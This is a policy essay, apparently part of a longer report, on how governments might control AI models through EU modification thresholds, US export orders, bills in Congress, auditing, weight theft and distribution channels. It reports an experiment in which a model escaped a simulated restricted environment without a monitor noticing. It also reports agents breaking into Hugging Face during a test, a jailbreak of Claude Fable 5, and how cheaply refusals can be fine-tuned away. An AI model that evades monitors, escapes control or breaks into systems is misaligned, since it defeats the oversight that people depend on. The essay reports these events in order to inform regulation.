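The closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road measurements is a record of what a model does in real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison. Providers of hosted models can keep such records, but nobody can collect them from private copies of an open-weight model. Even for hosted models, the records are getting harder to interpret. In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it tried in the weakest environment,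 it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full report on this work, says that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

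### Which copies have passed

Even a perfect test shows only how one version of a model behaves, so a regulator needs some way to tell whether another file is the same version. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Exact copies have the same hash, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Anyone can therefore evade a list of forbidden hashes by making a trivial change. A list of permitted hashes would exclude every altered file, including the harmless compressed versions that people make to run a model on a laptop.

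Comparing the weights themselves works better. Light fine-tuning changes them only slightly, so an inspector who has both files can usually show that one model came from the other. But this shows where a model came from, not how it behaves, and R1 and R1 1776 would count as closely related. The comparison also fails for a distilled model, which has its own weights.

The law must then specify who is responsible for an altered copy. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines presume such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure,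 the threshold becomes a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others. Above the threshold, a modifier generally has to document only the modification, but all the duties apply for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A small alteration uses far less computation than these figures. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a developer that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If someone then removes the model's refusals by training it three times on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each, that takes 1.5 million tokens and 6.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations,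 or about half an hour on one data-centre chip. The threshold is more than 3 million times higher, and even the lowest fallback figure is more than 50,000 times higher. The modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider under this presumption.

The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes would not take on a developer's duties. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines say few current modifications are likely to qualify. Gomes calls the result a blind spot, because the most dangerous changes need almost no computation. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission intends to judge significance case by case, so it could still argue that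 removing safeguards changes a model's systemic risk, however little computation that takes. A company that builds an altered model into a product may also be subject to the rules on that product.

To close this gap, a drafter could base the duty on what the modifier does with the model. Anyone who offered an altered model to the public would first have to repeat the tests that the original had passed. At China's minimum sample sizes, the two refusal tests total 600 questions, which a computer can run for a few dollars, although paying people to check 1,000 longer answers would cost much more. This duty would have applied to both Perplexity and Microsoft, and Microsoft could have used the results to show that its version was safer. It would not affect someone who alters a model at home and never shares it.

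## Controlling a model before release and while it is hosted

Nobody can make a hobbyist who modifies a model repeat its safety tests, but a government can easily find the company that trained the original. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Until a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can get the model's filters changed or the model withdrawn everywhere with one order to the developer. After publication, the same order affects only the developer's own service and download page.

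In June 2026 the US government used this power on two of Anthropic's models, under a law written for other purposes.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Taking part was voluntary, as two members of Congress noted in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

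At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a written order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that same day. Its older models stayed available.

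Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached government officials (MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The officials feared that hostile users could do the same and gain access to the hacking abilities that the safeguards were meant to block.

The legal basis was export control, the same body of law that once covered encryption. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the action the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a general rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted published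 weights. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. No general control on models was therefore in force in 2026, and the department acted by letter against two named products.

American export law applies even to some sharing of technology inside the country. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. The statute also exempts most export decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional, but it will struggle to get a judge to review the evidence.

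### Why a rule for foreigners applied to everyone

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, because an email address and a payment card do not establish nationality. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that the company said it could not apply the restriction reliably in real time. Many people use the models through their employer's software and never open an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that such indirect use could also count as an export, and advised them to trace every internal tool that might call either model.

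Even a good nationality check would have left the company open to penalties. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 40 million foreign users and the check wrongly admits one in a hundred of them. Then 400,000 people would have forbidden access. The government can impose civil penalties for export violations without proving intent, and each penalty can exceed $300,000. Switching the models off for everybody was the only safe way to comply at short notice.

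Anthropic complied but objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. As far as the company could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic thought that no provider could prevent all narrow jailbreaks, and that making each one grounds for recall would halt new releases across the industry.

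The company had a commercial interest in this argument, and officials may have known things they did not put in the letter. But the last point is hard to answer, because if every model has some narrow jailbreak, a regulator cannot use the existence of one to decide which models should be withdrawn. The regulator needs to know how much harm the jailbreak makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools.

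The government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 gradually became available again to users worldwide. The government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, and Anthropic was to agree wider access with it. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to set up research teams to work on the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

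### Fast but crude

The order shows how much control a government has over a hosted model. Anthropic had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people, and the order took it off the market worldwide in an evening. Nine years of encryption controls, by contrast, could not recall any copies of PGP.

Export control is a poor way to require aligned models, though, because it regulates who receives a technology, not how the technology behaves. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as well as a foreign one, and if Anthropic had been able to apply the order literally, that criminal would have kept access while a hospital's security team in Canada lost it. The letter also didn't set a standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later wrote that the two weeks of talks had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests,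 which is different from doing what users legitimately intend. Drafters who leave "aligned" undefined should expect officials to interpret it as alignment with national interests.

The order did lead Anthropic to promise early access, which the voluntary scheme had not guaranteed, although this was still only a promise. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors had to consider the risk that the government might switch its models off again. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

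### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for such a statute. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to a 269-page discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

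*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although a Senate draft reported in September would have.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
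|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model needs | To meet safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |
| How the government blocks a model | The Commerce Secretary forbids release or issues an emergency order | The regulator withholds approval | The regulator blocks a model it finds dangerous |

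SAFE comes closest to a requirement for aligned models, because officials could write standards for behaviour and refuse any model that didn't meet them. It is also the only one of the three that currently has sponsors from both parties. Under MONITOR, a developer can't release a model until the regulator approves it, while FRONTIER allows the release unless the regulator steps in. If the regulator is too overworked to act, the model is therefore held back under MONITOR but can be released under FRONTIER.

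SAFE also applies before a company uses a model internally, which matters because unreleased models can do damage too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so a rule about public release would not have covered them. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

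The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If the bill has not passed by 3 January 2027, it will lapse with the current Congress and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If Congress then passed it in March 2027, most of its requirements would not apply to developers until September 2028. By then people could probably download a better model than any on sale when the president signed the bill.

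### How dangerous a model must be

The bills do not specify how much danger justifies blocking a model. Anthropic proposed a threshold in a draft bill that it circulated privately and *Politico* published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

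Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER and might make dangerous releases even harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of the draft.

The June order would almost certainly have failed under those terms, at least if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, because a few minor software flaws fall far short of $1 billion in damage. Supporters of the draft can count this as a success, because it would have spared millions of customers a pointless interruption. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a product whose abilities people are still discovering months after launch. A regulator might have good evidence that a model could help build a weapon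 but no evidence that anyone was about to use it for that. The government can reasonably wait for clearer signs with a hosted model, because it can still withdraw the model later. It has only one chance to stop publication of the weights, so the threshold for blocking publication should be lower.

Such a threshold also covers much less than alignment. A model that lies to its users, or deletes a customer's files while trying to finish a task, would fall far below it. A statute that blocks only catastrophically dangerous models would have to leave these faults to standards like those in SAFE or to other branches of law.

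*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Court review would fix one of the worst features of the June order, which did not require anyone independent to look at the evidence.

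### Who should run the tests

A power to block models is of little use if the regulator can't find out which ones are dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about another blueprint for frontier regulation, in which the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. It suggests that because there are so few laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

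Rough arithmetic supports the point about speed. If five companies each release six models a year and each review takes 30 days, the agency would have between two and three reviews under way at a time, which a modest staff could manage. If every weekly change to a model counted as a new release, that number would rise to about 21, which is one reason to require a full review only for significant changes.

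Private assessors would bring more people, and perhaps better-paid ones. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that, in the draft FRONTIER grew out of, these licensed auditors would check whether a company was following its own safety framework and whether its precautions were adequate. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition does not address the more common problem that auditors want to be hired again.

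In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues compared two ways of auditing factories' pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. A law that uses private assessors for AI models could copy all three features at little cost, and AI companies could still pay for the system through a levy.

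Schiff wrote in September that independent monitors working inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). A monitor who works inside the company is more likely to hear about a worrying result that was never formally reported, but may also adopt the company's views after a few years.

### Licensing and open weights

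Critics of licensing argue, plausibly, that it would end open-weight releases near the frontier. A regulator can withdraw permission for a hosted model if something goes wrong, but can't recall weights once they are published. An official who approves a harmful model will be blamed for it, while hardly anyone will notice the useful models that an official refused, so most officials would refuse to allow open-weight releases.

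The argument had already divided the industry by the summer. Nvidia organised the July letter in defence of open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days. Anthropic did not sign, but said it opposed a ban on open-weight models. Masnick (2026) replied in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company wanted to ban everything that made such models good.

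Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that the bill under discussion in the Senate would apply only to models with the most advanced abilities, so nearly all of the two million models on Hugging Face would need no permission. Legislators can also adjust a duty to fit open weights, as California's did in 2024. An early version of the state's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, but developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. After protests, the bill's author limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, though the governor still vetoed the bill.

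A regulator could also test each new open-weight model with its safeguards removed and compare it with the models people can already download. If the new model adds no serious ability, refusing permission to release it would not make anyone safer. Amazon's Ergo would probably pass on general ability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was available a month earlier and was closer to the frontier. Under this rule, American developers could keep publishing models, but they could never be the first to publish a dangerous ability. Chinese companies still could, because an American licence would not bind them, so whether the rule makes sense depends on what governments do about foreign models.

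The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, on the grounds that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default supplier of them. A safe harbour protects people from legal claims if they meet stated conditions. A law could combine this protection with a licence, so that developers who passed the tests would know their legal position.

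### Whether weights are speech

In the United States a licence to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. The challenger's argument would run roughly as follows:

1. Publishing a file of weights is speech.
2. A law that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint.
3. The government can justify a prior restraint only in extreme cases, and this isn't one.

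The first premise is the weakest. The Bernstein panel protected only code that programmers read. Nobody can read a trillion weights, and nobody wrote them to express anything. The challenger can answer that the law protects music even though nobody can read a music file either. But a music file plays back something a person chose to say, whereas a model produces sentences its developer never thought of. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

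A better defence of the premise is that researchers learn from weights. They examine published models to find out how the models represent facts or why they refuse a request, and they share altered models to show one another what they have found. This is scientific communication, but biologists also send each other bacteria, and few lawyers would call a rule on handling anthrax a restraint on speech.

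Even a court that accepted the first premise might reject the second. The *Corley* judges upheld the ban on DeCSS because of what the program did when somebody ran it. A licence that depended on whether a model could help design a pathogen would fit that reasoning well, but one that depended on the opinions in its output would not. Much of what people mean by alignment, including honesty and respect for social values, falls between the two. The more of this a drafter puts into the test, the more the test will look like government control of content. A standard like China's, which includes questions on political history and belief, could not survive in an American court.

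On the third premise, the Supreme Court has allowed some systems of prior approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a film censor had to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and go promptly to court. A licensing scheme for models could meet those conditions. The June order met none of them, but it concerned access to a service rather than publication.

Courts have also taken national security seriously in cases about technical files. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend export controls on files for 3D-printing guns while a lawsuit went ahead, partly because nobody could undo the publication if the government later won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. An older case shows that a court order can fail to keep information secret. In March 1979 a judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a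 hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had published similar information.

A narrow licence based on dangerous abilities, with firm deadlines and a right of appeal, would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge. No court has yet ruled on model weights, so this prediction is based on cases about other things.

### Leaks and theft

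All of this control depends on the developer keeping the weights private. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it was unusually good and behaved like the models of Mistral, a French company. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a watermarked, compressed copy of an older model. Mensch suggested that the anonymous user credit the company but did not demand the file's removal. By then other people were converting the file into formats they could fine-tune, and building new models from it.

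Mistral had given the file to customers so that they could run the model themselves, as many banks and government departments prefer to do for privacy. The leak involved no hacker. A watermark may show which customer was careless, and the fear of being identified may make people more careful, but the watermark can't bring the copies back. Meta had likewise shared Llama with approved researchers a year before, and its leaked copies couldn't be brought back either.

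Frontier developers mostly avoid this risk by not releasing their models' weights. Spies or dishonest employees could still steal the weights, and a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to do so. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. At 1 megabit per second, copying out a 1,500 GB model would take about 139 days, giving security staff plenty of time to notice. A 13.5 GB model would take only 30 hours, so the method does little to protect small models.

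The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Prompt reports of such incidents would let officials warn likely targets and ask hosting companies to refuse to host a stolen model. By then, however, the regulator could no longer control that model through licensing, and the thief would have it without any of the filters the regulator had approved. A statute should therefore set security standards for everyone who holds a copy of the model, including customers, and apply them from the day training ends.

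## Acting on the channels through which models reach users

Once a model's weights are public, through release or theft, a rule can still bind the companies that bring the model to its users. Most people get software from an app store, a website they found through a search engine, or an employer who chose it for them. If a model disappeared from those places and a decent alternative remained, few people would go to much trouble to get it back. A rule on these companies relies on that inertia, so the authorities don't have to find every copy.

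### What each carrier can check

| Carrier | How it could check a model | What a user must do to avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Make developers declare which model an app uses, and remove apps that use a forbidden one | Open the service in a browser, or install the app from elsewhere, which is easier on Android than on an iPhone |
| Model repository | Demand test results from anyone who uploads weights, and compare new files with known models | Download the file from a repository abroad or a file-sharing network |
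| Cloud host that offers ready-made models | Look up each model before offering it | Use a host abroad, or rent chips and load the weights |
| Cloud host that only rents out chips | Make customers state what they run, and follow up complaints | Give a false answer |
| Search engine | Drop pages that offer forbidden weights | Use another search engine or follow a link from a forum |
| Payment firm | Refuse payments to sellers of forbidden models | Pay another way, or download a free model |

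App stores can act quickly, but only against apps whose model they can identify. In February 2025 DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores at the request of the country's privacy regulator, and the app returned about ten weeks later. Meanwhile, people who already had the app could keep using it, and everyone else could use the website. An app that sends its requests to the developer's own server is harder to check, because the store can't see which model runs there. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

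Cloud companies that offer ready-made models know which models they are running but rarely test them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says that Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, and leaves customers to assess risk and safety. A government could test the models and let cloud companies look up the results. CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but officials kept the results internal for months. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations, including of Chinese models.

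A company that only rents out chips knows much less. It can see who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but it normally doesn't inspect customers' files, and many customers would leave if it did.

Payment firms can get a website to change its rules within weeks. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people. Its card processor dropped it anyway, because the site still allowed sexual images. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Those files were mostly small add-ons that take minutes to move. A 1,500 GB model would be harder to rehost, though not for someone with a fast connection and a reason to do it. Payment firms have no leverage over a free model. IANS reports that Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company,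 both told congressional investigators they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use.

### Britain's website blocks

The best evidence on whether this sort of friction changes behaviour comes from film piracy. British courts ordered the country's six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block piracy websites in several waves. The films stayed online, and users could get round the blocks by finding another site, using a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or paying for a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

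Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared three of these waves. For the 2014 wave, they had browsing records for 24,620 British internet users from a company that pays people to let software track them. The records covered August 2014 to February 2015, about three months before and after the blocks. For the two earlier waves, the company released only averages for ten groups of users, each with at least 200 people.

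| Wave | Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Other piracy sites | Paid legal streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Down 80% to 95%, depending on the group | Visits rose | No increase |
| November 2013 | 19 | Down 80% to 90% | Total piracy fell | Up by about as much as in 2014 |
| November 2014 | 53 | Down 88% | Visits fell | Up 7% to 12% among affected users |

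A simple comparison of streaming before and after the blocks would have misled the researchers, because streaming was growing anyway. Panel members who had hardly used the blocked sites went from 1.5 visits a month to paid streaming sites to 2.2. There was also no untouched group to compare with, since the blocks applied to nearly everyone. The researchers therefore used the fact that a block matters more to someone who visited the blocked sites every day than to someone who never did. They estimated

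Visits<sub>*it*</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>Month<sub>*t*</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>Intensity<sub>*i*</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>(Intensity<sub>*i*</sub> × Month<sub>*t*</sub>) + μ<sub>*i*</sub> + ε<sub>*it*</sub>

where Visits is the number of visits person *i* made to a type of site in month *t*, Intensity is how often that person had used the blocked sites beforehand, μ<sub>*i*</sub> stands for the person's fixed habits and ε<sub>*it*</sub> for chance. The important number is β<sub>3</sub>, which measures whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed more than light users did in a given month. It should be near zero before the blocks, and any movement afterwards is the estimated effect.

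In 2012 the heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their visits to it from 231 a month to 12. Their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month, and their visits to VPN sites rose from 0.6 to 1.7. In 2014 the heaviest users of the 53 blocked sites cut their visits to those sites from 85 to 16. Their visits to unblocked piracy sites also fell, from 179 to 62, and their visits to paid streaming sites rose from 1.0 to 3.2. The 2014 group had only 122 people, and some of the fall in piracy may have happened because people chosen for an unusually busy three months tend to be less busy afterwards.

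Danaher and colleagues explain the difference by the effort of finding and learning to use a new source. A person who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses every site they know has to search through unfamiliar ones, some of which carry malware, and Netflix starts to look easier. Blocking many sites may also convince people that the authorities are serious.

Some of the extra effect of the 2013 and 2014 blocks may have come from better legal alternatives. Netflix had launched in Britain only four months before the 2012 block, so people who lost The Pirate Bay then had fewer legal places to go. The study also followed users for only about three months after each wave, too briefly to show whether they later returned to piracy.

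Earlier research on piracy helps show which carriers matter most. When American authorities shut down Megaupload in 2012, they removed a huge store of pirated files and broke the many sites that linked to it. Digital sales and rentals of Hollywood films then rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. Closing Kino.to, a German site that only listed links, did not increase legal viewing, and new link sites soon replaced it. Hugging Face resembles Megaupload because it is also a central store of files, and many of the programs that run models at home download weights from it. But Megaupload's 25 petabytes of material were hard to replace, while one leading model fits on a single disk. Search engines also have some influence. One study found that book sales rose by 15% when a company got pirated copies removed from websites and search results.

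These findings suggest that a rule should bind all the large carriers at once, since people would mostly move to another repository if only one removed a model. But the effects might be smaller for AI models than for films, because a British film pirate could get much the same film legally for a few pounds, whereas AISI found that a cybersecurity task cost about 45 times as much with a leading American model as with a comparable Chinese one.

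### Kaspersky and TikTok

The United States has recently tried twice to cut off a foreign product through the companies that carry it. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The department reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help Russia's intelligence services, and that antivirus software has deep access to the computer it runs on. Just Security notes that the quality of the product did not affect the decision.

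People who already had the program could legally keep it, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business, and in September it replaced its program on many customers' computers with UltraAV, another company's product, which surprised some of them. Google removed Kaspersky's apps from its store, even for people outside the United States. The ban worked, and it affected users in countries that had not adopted it. But it worked in large part because antivirus software needs updates, and a downloaded model keeps working without them.

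The TikTok law was a stronger measure against a far more popular product. Congress passed it in April 2024 and gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business. After that date, app stores that distributed TikTok and companies that hosted it would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. With 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. It accepted the government's concern about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data and assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

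TikTok stopped working in the United States on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The service came back the next day, after Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to punish the companies that carried it. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the delay. Apple and Google did not return the app to their stores until 13 February, when they had written assurances from the attorney general. In the meantime, TikTok let Android users download the app from its website. A joint venture with a majority of non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

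The law's penalties were large enough to make carriers obey overnight, but the law had no effect once the president declined to enforce it. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting courts or private parties enforce the rule as well, though that takes away an administration's freedom to bargain. Danaher and colleagues cite a similar case in Sweden, where a study found that music sales rose by 36% for six months after a tough new anti-piracy law, then returned to normal when enforcement became lax.

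### The dispute over Kimi K3

Both precedents came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had tried to restrict Chinese open models the year before, but officials who wanted to protect innovation had stopped every attempt. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 revived the idea of restrictions.

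| Option | Whom it would bind | State of play in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Put developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations | American suppliers and partners of those developers | Zhipu on the list since January 2025, no new listings over distillation by mid-October |
| Make hosts guarantee a model's security and pay for breaches | Cloud companies | Considered in 2025, not adopted |
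| Use supply-chain powers, as with Kaspersky | Hosts and business users | Drafted in 2025, not adopted |
| Warn companies officially | Nobody | Advisory on distillation published in September |
| Ban government purchases | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Bills before Congress |

The Entity List looks like the weakest of these against weights that are already public. Zhipu (Z.ai) has been on it for almost two years, yet Just Security reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. Hugging Face's staff used one to investigate the July break-in. Listing Moonshot may matter more for K3, because the model's licence requires companies to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first if they sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue. A large American cloud company would hesitate to sign a contract with a listed firm.

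Supply-chain powers fit the problem better because the Commerce Department could use them to bar American companies from hosting a model or sending requests to a Chinese service. Just Security describes two approaches. The department could name one developer at a time, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a whole category, as it did in January 2025 when it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. A category would also cover later developers, but officials would need test results to define it sensibly.

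The companies such a rule would bind have mostly opposed broad restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists the first 25 signatories of the industry letter of 24 July, including Hugging Face and Microsoft. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including Amazon (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). These companies profit from distributing open models, but they also know better than most what compliance would involve.

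Anthropic opposed a ban but did not sign. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that it was the only major AI laboratory missing from the list on 27 July. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Those laboratories would gain customers from a ban, which is a reason to examine their safety arguments carefully but doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

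In October Anthropic tried to slow its Chinese rivals with technical measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new limits on how customers can extract Claude's reasoning and a detector that wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. Anthropic said these measures had cut the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%. If that holds, the measures may make future Chinese models worse, but they don't affect those already published.

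The government has done little to the channels themselves. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June, before K3, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In August the White House finished a framework for cooperating with developers before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models alone once they are out, and quotes a person who described limits on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and procurement.

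Congress has concentrated on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies. Zhou explains that it also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or compression, so renaming a model would not avoid the ban. The ban would presumably cover Composer 2. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its own defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. Another bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and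 publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

A purchasing ban can be the first step toward a ban on all sales. Kaspersky lost its federal customers in 2017 and the rest of the American market in 2024.

### How much American firms use these models

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began asking companies which AI models they run. The committees published the answers on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run.

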